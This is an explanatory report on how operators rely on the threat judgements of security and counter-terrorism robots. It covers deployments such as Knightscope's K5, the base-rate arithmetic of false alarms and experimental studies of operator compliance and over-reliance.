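# How operators rely on the judgement of security and counter-terrorism robots

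## Security robots, what they judge and who supervises them

Security robots are mobile machines that police forces, airports and property owners use to watch places, check people and approach dangerous objects. Most roll on wheels at walking pace, some walk on four legs, and a few in China have a human shape. They carry cameras and usually a loudspeaker. They report to a remote operator, who supervises them and decides what to do about their reports. Many send judgements as well as pictures. A judgement classifies a person, an object or a place as a threat or as harmless, or recommends an action.

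An operator can err by following a robot's judgement when it is wrong or by ignoring it when it is right. Almost no published study observes counter-terrorism operators working with robots that judge threats, so the evidence on both errors comes from simulated missions, airport screening, online experiments and a few deployments. Those deployments are mostly in places like parking garages, apartment complexes and city streets, where trespassing is common and attacks are very unlikely.

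### Four jobs

Patrol robots have the most to judge. The K5, from the Californian company Knightscope, drives set routes through car parks and campuses and detects people, electronic devices and number plates, according to Knightscope's sales page *The Autonomous Security Force*. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) gave a robot named Xavier a harder task in a three-week trial in September 2021. It had to detect smoking in prohibited areas, illegal hawking, badly parked bicycles, gatherings of more than five people and motorised vehicles on footpaths. Dubai Police claim that their driverless patrol vehicle, the DPR2, can detect even more, including people with bladed weapons, street fights and thefts, according to Gulf News' *Robotic patrol can detect wanted individuals, vehicles and suspicious activity*. In all three cases, a person decides whether the event matters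 and whom to send.

Some of these judgements are much easier for the operator to check than others. A number plate either matches a list or does not, and the operator can read it in the picture. A theft from a car can look much like a man fetching a bag from his own car, so the operator has to weigh the robot's label against an ambiguous image.

Access control means establishing whether someone may pass a gate or a secure door. San Antonio International Airport planned to use a K5 for this in 2024. Staff there set off door alarms by accident every day, and federal rules require a response to each one. According to San Antonio Report, the robot would connect the airport's command centre with whoever had set off the alarm, so that an official could check the person's badge and confirm their clearance. The robot would decide very little, since the official would judge whether the person was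 allowed to be there. Knightscope also sells a fixed device for entrances that recognises faces and number plates. A match is itself a judgement, because the device identifies the visitor before anyone on duty looks.

Police use robots for reconnaissance, sending one ahead of a team to see what the team would face. One such robot is Spot, a four-legged machine from the American firm Boston Dynamics. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) describes several cases. In St Petersburg, Florida, in 2022, Spot approached a man who had crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, so that officers could see whether he was armed. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, police used Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers, and then used tear gas. Spot's sensors handle navigation and mapping, and the robot places its own feet.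 An operator steers it with a tablet and watches live video, which other officers can follow on larger screens, and people judge whether a suspect is armed. Experimenters often give a simulated scout more to do, such as declaring a building safe before a soldier enters it, but none of the police robots in Kelly's account makes that kind of judgement.

Bomb disposal has the longest history of the four jobs. Police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and the practice spread in the early 2000s, as Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, told Kelly. A technician drives the robot up to a suspicious package, examines it through the cameras, works the arm, and decides whether the package is a bomb and what to do about it. The technician depends on the radio link, the cameras and the gripper, any of which can fail, but none of them classifies the package.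 Decades of this work show that technicians will act through a robot at a distance. There is little evidence in it of whether they would accept a robot's judgement that a package is harmless, which is the kind of reliance at issue with patrol robots.

### One alert, from camera to officer

The Star's *Autonomous robots to weed out ‘undesirable social behaviours’ in Singapore* (2021) describes one of Xavier's alerts in the town centre of Toa Payoh. When the robot comes upon a man smoking where it is not allowed, it sends video within seconds to a command and control centre. An analytics system there checks for visual signs such as the man's posture and the outline of the cigarette in his mouth. As HTX described the design, a detection simultaneously triggers an alert to the centre and a message to the public on the robot's display, so the smoker may read the message before any officer has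 looked at the footage. The process went no further in the trial, and an agency spokesperson said, according to NDTV, that the robots would not do law enforcement.

Knightscope's current model carries an alert further, through seven levels. Suppose a man is in a closed car park at two in the morning, and a K5's camera and thermal sensor detect him (level one). Software sorts and classifies the event, and closes it if it looks routine (level two). If it doesn't, other cameras turn towards him, a robot may move closer, and a recorded voice may warn him off (level three). The first person involved is a remote analyst, who checks the event and can speak to the man through the robot or arrange for someone to go (level four). A supervisor then assesses the risk and decides whether to escalate (level five). A guard goes to the spot (level six), and the police come if the facts meet the legal threshold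 (level seven).

People can stop a mistaken alert at each of the last four levels. The analyst can dismiss it, the supervisor can decline to escalate, and the guard or the police officer can talk to the man and let him go. Some places have laws on what these checks must involve. The man can also help by answering through the two-way audio or showing a staff pass, although by then the system has already treated him as a suspect.

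Some of these checks depend on the robot more than others. The analyst sees the scene mainly through the cameras that feed the classifier, so a poor angle or bad light can mislead the software and also leave the analyst without a better view to correct it. The guard is the first person to see the scene independently, but he arrives knowing that the system has flagged someone.

Nobody can intervene in the events that the software closes at level two. If it files a real break-in as routine, the analyst receives nothing and nobody further along responds. This part of the chain has changed most since the K5 first appeared. eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun* described a version, with deployments starting in 2015, in which someone had to look at each alert in a browser and respond if necessary. The robot itself could only record and make a loud noise. Knightscope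 now says that 90% of ordinary security alerts are noise and that software should resolve those before they reach a human. The company gives no test to support the figure and no count of real incidents among the events that the software closes. Most alerts may well be worthless, because real threats are rare enough to make most alarms false, but that does not establish that the software discards the right ones.

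Other systems involve people at different stages. Undaunted, an Atlanta company that supplies four-legged robots to apartment complexes, keeps a person connected to each robot throughout. Its founder, Bryan Dinner, said in IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* that "there is a person on the other side of every robot". At Changi Airport in Singapore, patrol robots give the police operations room a raised, all-round view and a two-way voice link. According to Singapore Police Force's *Operationalisation Of Patrol Robots At Changi Airport Terminal 4* (2023), they can also use lights, a siren and speakers to enforce a cordon or warn bystanders until officers arrive, so the public receives the warning before any officer has seen the scene in person.

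### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers who study operators distinguish between several things that people conflate in everyday speech. For example, a robot might report a man trying car doors on the top floor of a garage.

Trust is the operator's attitude or expectation that the robot will serve her goals when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. She trusts the robot if she expects an alert to be genuine before she has looked at anything. Reliance is behaviour. She relies on the robot when she lets its judgement settle her own decision, for example by sending a guard because it raised an alert. Over-reliance is following the robot when it is wrong, as when the guard she sends stops a man who had forgotten where he parked. Under-reliance is rejecting the robot's judgement when it is right, as when she closes an alert about a thief because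 the last five were about owners fumbling with their keys.

An operator's trust is well calibrated when it matches how often the robot is right. Suppose a robot's alerts from a parking garage are right nine times in ten by day and five times in ten at night. A well-calibrated operator expects most daytime alerts to be genuine, but knows a night alert is as likely to be false as genuine and checks the footage. An operator who has the same moderate trust in the robot at all hours is too suspicious by day and too trusting at night, even if her average level of trust is about right.

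How much operators trust a robot can differ from how much they rely on it. An operator with thirty video feeds and no time may act on the alerts of a robot she thinks is poor, because she has nothing else to go on. Another may think highly of the robot and still check every alert because her employer's rules require it. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a person the robot flags, and an experiment that measures only attitudes doesn't establish whether operators will act on the robot's judgement.

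An operator can agree with a robot without relying on it. If she watches the video, sees a man force a lock and sends a guard, she has acted on what she saw, and would have done so whatever label the robot had attached. A log in which operators sent someone out on 95% of alerts would look the same whether they had checked every alert carefully or none at all. Experimenters separate agreement from reliance by recording the person's own judgement before showing the robot's, or by making the robot wrong on purpose and watching what people do.

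Identifying over-reliance or under-reliance also requires knowing what actually happened. An experimenter knows this because they wrote the scenario. A guard in a garage may discover that an alert was false, but if the operator closes a genuine alert, or the robot never raises one, the theft may be discovered days later or not at all. Field data therefore tend to show false alarms more readily than misses.

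### The deployment record

Proof News, a nonprofit outlet, found evidence of at least 21 security robot deployments in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended (*The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, 404 Media, August 2026). Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

The reporters contacted contract holders and searched news coverage, so both numbers are minimums and probably overrepresent cities and airports relative to private sites. A casino can adopt or return a robot without a council vote or a press enquiry. Knightscope announced in 2024 that one casino was the tenth property to receive its robots under an agreement with a single entertainment company. The company claims 434 clients on its sales page, but it does not separate robot clients from those for its fixed emergency towers. Thirteen out of 21 therefore suggests that programmes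 under public scrutiny often end early, but it is not a failure rate for security robots in general.

Dublin, Ohio, has the best-documented case. A K5 that the city called DubBot began patrolling a parking garage on 25 July 2025, and the city ended the pilot on 12 May 2026. In that time, as Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reported, the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. The city's stated reason was that the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs". It had paid $128,080 for a year of two robots and expected $60,532 back, since the second robot, meant for a riverside park, never entered service. (Proof News places DubBot itself in a park, apparently by confusion with the second machine.)

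The figure of zero could mean that the garage had no crime in ten months, that the robot scared offenders away, or that it missed several offences. Knutsson, who writes on technology for Fox News, reported that Dublin collected no other performance figures because the pilot was meant to test the robot before any expansion. There is also no count of the alerts the robot raised or of the police responses to them.

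At San Antonio airport the robot failed at more basic tasks. KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024) reported that the city council voted 7 to 3 in February 2024 for a contract worth $109,000 over five years, starting with a one-year subscription at $21,000. When Knightscope announced the delivery, it said the robot would help staff respond to door alarms more efficiently. The airport declined to continue after a one-month test. An airport spokesperson told Proof News that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Knutsson adds problems with camera focus and with the live video and audio. An official in the command centre cannot check a badge that the robot has not reached or brought into focus, so the trial did not test whether officials would believe the robot.

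New York's then mayor, Eric Adams, put a K5 on the overnight shift in the Times Square subway station. The programme lapsed when the pilot expired in 2024. City leaders gave no reason for not renewing it and did not answer Proof News' questions about why. Officers had to escort the robot, according to press reports from the time that Knutsson summarises, so it saved no police time, however good its judgements were. The reports also noted that it could not use stairs.

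Smaller programmes ended in similar ways. Salem, Oregon, used three Daxbot robots to deter trespassing in a downtown parking garage for three months, then stopped in April 2026 for lack of further funding. A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints about the garage are well down since the pilot ended, but he could not say whether this was due to the robots' lingering effect or new traffic-calming devices. In Tempe, Arizona, Daxbots that had ordered a regular visitor off the premises stopped doing so after a while, and later disappeared. Neither the site nor the company explained why.

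The stated and reported causes of the ended contracts mostly concern movement, communication and money. None of the accounts describes an operator who stopped trusting the robot's threat judgements or trusted them too readily. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argued to Proof News that the judgements are also a problem because AI systems that do well in narrow conditions can do very badly in situations outside their training data. This could plausibly explain why such robots might disappoint in a busy public space, but the record of ended contracts does not test it.

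Public information about several other programmes that are running or growing is mostly a list of features. Dubai Police showed an upgraded DPR2 at the World Police Summit 2026. An officer from the force's artificial intelligence department explained to Gulf News how face recognition, number-plate recognition and "predictive behavioural analysis" lead to an alert in the operations room. Gulf News gives no figures for patrols, alerts or errors. Telling a fight or a theft from ordinary behaviour is difficult, and a demonstration at an exhibition stand cannot show how well the vehicle does it in a residential street.

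In July 2026 a robot police post entered service in the Bantian area of Shenzhen, in southern China, with humanoid, wheeled and four-legged robots, drones and driverless patrol cars. *坂田机器人警务站正式投用* (解 and 全, 2026), a local newspaper article, reports that the machines patrol automatically, recognise abnormal behaviour and help look for missing people, while commanders watch the video on a large screen, make the decisions and issue the orders. The authorities say the robots assist officers and do not replace them, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols*.

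The city's traffic police announced their own mixed force of robots and officers in the same month. *机警战队出动* (解 and 赖, 2026) describes two robots at a junction that read the traffic lights and direct pedestrians by gesture and voice, while officers on motorcycles fill in where needed. These tasks require far simpler judgement than spotting a suspect. *Robots serve, patrol streets in S China's Shenzhen* (People's Daily Online, 2026) shows robots still on patrol in November, as the city prepared for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. These official or state-media accounts establish that the equipment is in use, but they report no hit rate, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with streets without robots.

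The claims about the Atlanta robots' results are stronger. A property manager told IBTimes UK that people used to sell drugs and break into cars in his parking lot after hours, and that occupancy has since reached 99.5%. A tenant said that she no longer hears gunshots. Neither statement includes crime figures from before and after the robots arrived, and a complex that buys a security robot may be making other changes at the same time. In a filmed encounter, a robot tells two suspected car thieves to get back, and they run off. Because a person can speak through every unit, a viewer cannot tell whether the software or the remote operator recognised the theft.

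Police in DeKalb County, in the Atlanta area, said that video from a security robot helped them identify and arrest a murder suspect, the local station WSB-TV reported. The police open the robots' live feeds only during qualifying incidents. The robot contributed a recording, which a fixed camera in the right place could also have supplied, and the case does not show whether anyone should act on the robot's alerts.

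Robot dogs have the clearest growth figures. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, according to data that Boston Dynamics gave to Kelly. Boston Dynamics sells the robot, but purchases by some named forces support its figure. The Massachusetts State Police own two, at about $250,000 each with add-ons, and their operator hopes for a third. New York's police gave up their first robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry, then reinstated the programme and bought two. Officers drive these robots and interpret their video, so the purchases are evidence that police will pay for a remote-controlled camera that can walk, but not yet that they will act on a robot's judgement of who is dangerous.

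## What a robot's alarm is worth when real threats are rare

A robot can detect most threats, rarely flag a harmless person, and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. This happens where threats are very rare, as they are in most places that security robots patrol. How much an operator should trust an alarm therefore depends on how common threats are there, as well as on how accurate the robot is.

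### How many alarms are real

The calculation uses three numbers. The hit rate, h, is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless people who trigger one. The base rate, p, is the share of observed people who are real threats.

Suppose a robot at a stadium gate observes 100,000 people over a season, and 10 of them are threats. If its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 2%, it raises an alarm for 9 of the 10 threats and about 2,000 of the 99,990 harmless people. Only 9 of its roughly 2,009 alarms are real, or about 0.45%.

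That percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that an alarm points to a real threat:

PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Here hp is the share of all people observed who are threats and trigger an alarm, and f(1 − p) is the share who are harmless and trigger one.

The alarm does carry information. Before it sounds, the odds that a given person is a threat are 1 to 9,999. The robot raises an alarm for 90% of threats and 2% of harmless people, so an alarm multiplies those odds by 45, to about 1 to 222. The person is now much more likely to be a threat than before, but is still almost certainly harmless.

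Developers and operators can therefore disagree about the same machine. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), written for managers of American defence and homeland security programmes, gives the example of a hypothetical cargo scanner that catches 90 of 100 explosive items and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless ones. The developer is pleased with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the operator has to deal with 590 alarms, of which only 15% are real. With the same error rates, an even smaller share of alarms would be real at a stadium, where bombs are much rarer than the one item in 100 in this example.

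A better hit rate would hardly help the stadium operator. If the robot caught all 10 threats, the predictive value would rise only from 0.45% to 0.50%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%. When threats are this rare, most alarms will be false unless the false-alarm rate is about as small as the base rate.

Real base rates for terrorism are far lower than one in 10,000. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates that about 3 people per 100 million in the West become global neojihadis, the terrorists he studies, each year. With that base rate and the stadium robot's error rates, about one alarm in 740,000 would be real. The comparison is rough because Sageman counts new terrorists in a whole population, while a gate robot screens only the people who come to the gate. Even so, no plausible correction would make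 most alarms real.

### Records from cameras and scanners

No security robot has a public record from which to calculate these numbers. Police face-recognition cameras do, and like some robots, they check whether passers-by match a watchlist. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the Metropolitan Police's cameras at Oxford Circus in London scanned 8,600 faces in February 2020 and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false-alarm rate was 0.08% of faces, which is the figure that matters to a passer-by. But an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know that 87.5% of the alerts were false.

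The share of the force's camera alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, South West Londoner reported. The 2020 figure equals seven in eight, so it may rest on little more than the Oxford Circus deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 13 confirmed false alerts in more than 200 deployments up to early September. The highest false-alarm rate in that period was 0.028% of faces scanned, in Cricklewood on 3 August, when the cameras scanned about 3,500 faces and one of the six alerts was false.

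These alerts are so reliable because the false-alarm rate is tiny and because people on the watchlist of about 18,000 names are fairly common in the crime hotspots where the police mostly place the cameras. In Cricklewood, at least one passer-by in 700 was on the list. A "true" alert means only that the person was on the list, which is much easier to establish than whether a stranger is about to attack someone. The police record doesn't count listed people whom the cameras missed.

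British Transport Police cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Even with a false-alarm rate as low as one in 330,000, the police received no correct alerts. Either almost nobody on the watchlist passed through or the cameras missed those who did.

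When police tested weapons scanners in the New York subway for 30 days in 2024, 118 of 2,749 scans (4.29%) were false positives, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. That is about twice the stadium robot's false-alarm rate.

All these devices examine people one at a time, so their false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless people examined. A patrol robot watches continuous video, where it's not clear what counts as one harmless case. One false alarm an hour is a rate of about 0.001% if the maker counts every frame at 25 frames a second, and much higher if the maker counts people. Cazares recommends that buyers of such systems ask for the number of false alarms per hour or per kilometre instead.

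### Sensitivity and the alarm threshold

A developer can always reduce false alarms by making the robot harder to set off, but it will then miss more threats. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study detectors of all kinds, separates this choice from the robot's ability to tell threats from harmless activity.

The theory assumes that the robot gives each person a score for how threatening they look. Threats tend to score higher than harmless people, but the scores overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the robot cannot tell threats from harmless people. The criterion is the score above which the robot raises an alarm. Better cameras or software can raise the sensitivity,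 while anyone with access to the settings can change the criterion.

The stadium robot has a d′ of about 3.3, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. With the sensitivity fixed at that value, moving the threshold has these effects on the same 100,000 people:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
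| Low | 99% | 16% | about 10 | about 15,600 | 0.06% |
| As in the example | 90% | 2% | 9 | about 2,000 | 0.45% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | about 6 | about 100 | 5.6% |

The high threshold gives the operator much more believable alarms, but the robot then misses four threats out of ten.

The appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the standard rule that an alarm's threshold should rise as threats become rarer and fall as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. Police already reason this way. In 2026 the Metropolitan Police set the threshold for their facial recognition cameras at 0.64. Tests at 0.58 and 0.56 had produced more false matches, particularly for Black people. One of the force's directors suggested in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* that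 a lower threshold could be justified during a terrorist attack. An attack makes it more likely that a suspect is nearby and makes missing him far worse, and both are reasons to accept more false alarms.

### When a check is worth its cost

A low predictive value doesn't by itself mean operators should ignore the alarms. Most fire alarms are false too, but Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* notes that they are still worth having, because the inconvenience is small and they occasionally save lives.

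If the stadium operator checks every alarm, she makes about 2,000 needless checks and finds 9 threats, or about 222 needless checks for each threat found. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if missing a threat is more than about 222 times as bad as making a needless check. In general, it must be more than (1 − PPV) / PPV times as bad.

Whether the alarms are worth checking depends heavily on what a check involves. If the operator watches ten seconds of video, all 2,009 alarms take less than six hours of her time over the season, and preventing even a modest crime would justify that. If a guard has to walk over and question someone for ten minutes, the same alarms take about 335 hours, and about 2,000 innocent people have to explain themselves. That may still be worthwhile if the threats are bombs. It's very unlikely to be worthwhile for smoking or badly parked bicycles. However, these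 offences are far more common than bombs, so a larger share of the alarms would be real.

The figure of 222 is an average, so it can mislead someone choosing a threshold. At the middle threshold in the table, the robot finds 3 more threats than at the high one but raises about 1,900 more false alarms, which means about 630 needless checks for each extra threat found. Operators could therefore be right to check every alarm the robot now raises and also right to make it raise fewer.

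The calculation also assumes that finding a threat prevents the harm. Kaplan and Kress (2005) studied that assumption separately in *Operational effectiveness of suicide-bomber-detector schemes*, by modelling how effective sensors would be in operation if they never missed a bomber or raised a false alarm. If guards can't reach an attacker in time, or if confronting him sets off the bomb, a true alarm is worth less than the full harm of the attack, so fewer false alarms are worth accepting for each true one.

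### What the operator's own look adds

Suppose the stadium operator examines the video behind each alarm. She confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, and her mistakes are independent of the robot's. About 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so about 7.5% of the confirmed alarms are real, up from 0.45%.

Raising the robot's threshold would also have cut the false alarms to about 100, but it would have left only 6 threats flagged. The operator's look leaves 8 flagged because it adds new evidence, which a change of threshold cannot do. Cazares argues similarly for using two machines in series. When a second, better scanner re-examines the 590 items that her cargo scanner flags, the share of final alarms that are real rises from 15% to 78%, while the combined hit rate falls from 90% to 88%.

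The operator can't recover the threat that the robot missed, and on average she dismisses about one of the nine that reach her.

If she accepts every alarm, the gain disappears. She passes on 9 true and 2,000 false alarms, as the robot would have done alone, although the organisation can still say that a human reviewed each one.

If she and the robot tend to make the same mistakes, the gain shrinks. Independence here means that she is no more likely to misjudge a harmless person whom the robot has flagged than any other harmless person. That is a strong assumption, because the robot's false alarms include the people whose clothing, posture or luggage looks most suspicious on camera, and the same features, or the same bad light, may mislead her. Knowing that the robot has raised an alarm can also influence what she sees. If she therefore confirms 30% of the false alarms instead of 5%, about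 600 remain and only 1.3% of the confirmed alarms are real. A test on randomly chosen visitors would not reveal the problem, because her error rate on them would still be 5%.

The operator's 90% hit rate may also be an overestimate. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in ordinary screening, where about 1% of patients had cancer, than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. Real threats are similarly rare for the operator, making up fewer than 1% of the alarms she reviews.

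She should still take the alarm into account. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best policy for a person working with such a system is to demand less evidence of a threat after an alarm and more after silence. This fits the stadium example, where one person in 223 is a threat after an alarm, compared with about one in 98,000 after silence. The danger is that she counts the robot's judgement twice, first as a reason to look and then as something she believes she has seen for herself. One safeguard is for her to record her own judgement before she sees the robot's and then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found this approach more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

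### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Each alarm leads to one of four outcomes, depending on whether the robot is right and whether the operator follows it. For the stadium operator with independent errors, the numbers are:

| | Operator follows the alarm | Operator overrides the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right | about 8 | about 1 |
| Robot is wrong | about 100 | about 1,900 |

The simplest measures come from the rows. Over-reliance is the share of the robot's wrong judgements that the operator follows, here 5%, and under-reliance is the share of its right judgements that she overrides, here 10%. The same four outcomes are possible when the robot stays silent, when following it means doing nothing.

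These measures count agreement as reliance, even though this operator judged every video for herself and the 100 false alarms she confirmed were her own mistakes. Experimenters can exclude such cases by recording a first decision before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts over-reliance only when someone starts out right, receives wrong advice and changes their mind. Under-reliance, which the paper calls incorrect self-reliance, is when someone starts out wrong, receives right advice and keeps their first answer.

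Suppose an experimenter shows an operator 100 people who each set off a false alarm. She first judges 95 of them harmless, then changes her mind about 19 of those after learning of the alarm. Her over-reliance is 19 out of 95, or 20%. Of 100 people who set off true alarms, she first judges 10 harmless, then changes her mind about 6 after learning of the alarm. She sticks with her judgement of the other 4, so her under-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The under-reliance figure is based on only ten cases because a skilled operator seldom disagrees with a robot that is right. Experiments therefore need many trials to measure under-reliance well.

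*Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise looks only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and it also reports the switch rate, the share of those cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer. This rate measures how much people rely on advice, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that it doesn't show whether they were right to.

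A high rate of agreement is even weaker evidence. The stadium robot classifies 98% of the 100,000 people correctly, nearly all of them as harmless, so an operator with perfect judgement would agree with it about 98% of the time. An operator who never responded would also agree about 98% of the time if the system recorded her silence as a verdict of "harmless" on everybody. The perfect operator would agree with only 0.45% of the robot's alarms, and an operator who agreed with a tenth of them would accept about 200 false alarms. An agreement rate means little until someone compares it with how often the robot was right in the same cases.

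The terms of signal detection theory also apply to how the operator handles advice. *Beyond AI advice* treats accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. An operator who switches to the robot's answer in 60% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong can tell good advice from bad to some extent. If training cuts both figures to 10%, her over-reliance has halved, but only because she has become suspicious of everything the robot reports. A study that reports only over-reliance cannot show whether an operator has become better at spotting errors or just more likely to reject advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models as overseers, makes the same distinction.

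Base rates also affect how well such results apply to a working operator. In *Adjust for Trust*, the AI's recommendations were right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in another, so participants had good reason to take them seriously. The stadium robot's alarms are right 0.45% of the time. If an operator there wrongly accepted 20% of the false alarms, she would send guards to about 400 innocent people to reach at most 9 threats. She might well learn to be more sceptical than the participants were. The experiment would then overstate her risk of accepting a false alarm and understate her risk of dismissing a real attack.

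## How operators respond to false alarms and missed threats

Operators change how they use a detector after seeing it make mistakes, and the change depends on the kind of mistake. After twenty false alarms, an operator may stop sending guards. After learning that the robot missed a burglar, she may start watching its video even when it hasn't raised an alarm.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

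Joachim Meyer, in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), suggested distinguishing compliance, which means acting on a detector's alarm, from reliance on silence, which means taking no action because the detector has raised no alarm. Meyer gave students a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production plant, with a warning indicator whose validity he varied. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

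A well-calibrated operator would comply with alarms according to their positive predictive value (the share that are real) and rely on silence according to the share of silent cases that are harmless. For the stadium robot these shares are 0.45% and about 99.999%, so she has good reason to doubt its alarms and almost none to doubt its silence. If operators reason like this, false alarms should reduce only their compliance, and misses should reduce only their reliance on silence.

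Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised an alarm in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's aid never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

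The aid that missed failures affected only how far users relied on its silence, as predicted. They reacted to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), but steered worse because they kept watching the gauge. The aid that raised false alarms affected both this reliance and the response to alarms. Its users took 1.69 seconds to react to a true alarm, and they steered badly even before any alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243 units, compared with about 100 to 130 for students who had a perfect aid or none. Since their aid never missed a failure, they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded.

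Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The constant alarms may have distracted the students. False alarms are easy to notice and annoying, so the students may have come to regard the whole aid as unreliable. Or they may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. The researchers doubted this last explanation because these students took longer than the others to decide. But the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so preparing for an alarm made sense. A patrol robot may be silent for hours, so its operator would have much less reason to prepare. False alarms might therefore reduce her reliance on the robot's silence less than they reduced the students' reliance on the aid's silence in this experiment.

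The slow reactions were not necessarily a mistake. Only 56% of the aid's alarms were real, so the students were right to check them. But checking did not make up for the bad aid. The students still accepted 35% of the false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) was 2.04, compared with 3.03 for students who had no aid.

### Airport screeners and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. The closest evidence from people who look for threats professionally comes from a Swiss research group that tests airport screeners on an X-ray simulator. An automated detector draws a red frame around anything in a cabin bag that might be explosive. The screener then either passes the bag or sends it to a colleague, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive.

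Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners, each using one of three simulated detectors. The standard detector, modelled on machines then in use, had a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Screeners who used it ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives, which lack the battery, wires and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless organic mass. As a result, the screeners and the detector together found fewer bare explosives than the detector would have alone.

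Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs, even with a detector that flagged only 21%, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from the group's research centre in Zurich. They could recognise these bombs themselves and needed the detector less.

The group made the task harder in a second experiment by hiding every bomb in an electronic device. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, analysed results from 98 screeners. Some saw the devices in separate trays, and others saw them inside packed bags. The detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. Screeners overrode 42% of its correct alarms when the devices were in trays and 54% when they were in bags.

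The table shows how often screeners followed alarms, whether true or false. The 2022 totals combine the researchers' separate figures for the two types.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were real | Alarms screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (2020) | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms (2020) | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags (2020) | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |
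| Devices in trays (2022) | 75% | 9% | 26% | about 25% |
| Devices in bags (2022) | 75% | 9% | 26% | about 18% |

In most rows, the share of alarms that screeners followed is close to the share that were real. This apparent calibration does not show that screeners could tell real alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms were real, a perfect screener would follow only those, but a screener who followed 30% at random would produce the same match and miss most of the bombs the detector had found.

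In 2022 the real screeners followed 58% of true alarms and 13% of false ones with devices in trays, and 46% and 8% with devices in bags. They were clearly using their own judgement, but it wasn't good enough to justify how confidently they overrode the detector. Together, the screeners and the detector found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, although the detector alone had flagged 75%.

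Huegli and colleagues also conclude that the screeners relied too much on the detector when it gave no alarm, because they missed 60% of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. The evidence for this is weaker. Each screener saw only four such bombs. Screeners with no detector must also have missed nearly half or more of the bombs in trays, because they found fewer than the aided group did. No group searched packed bags without a detector, so some of the 82% may be bombs that screeners would have missed anyway.

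Among the 59 aided screeners who filled in a trust questionnaire, trust was not significantly related to either compliance with alarms or reliance on silence. An employer who surveyed these screeners' trust would have learned very little about who was ignoring alarms.

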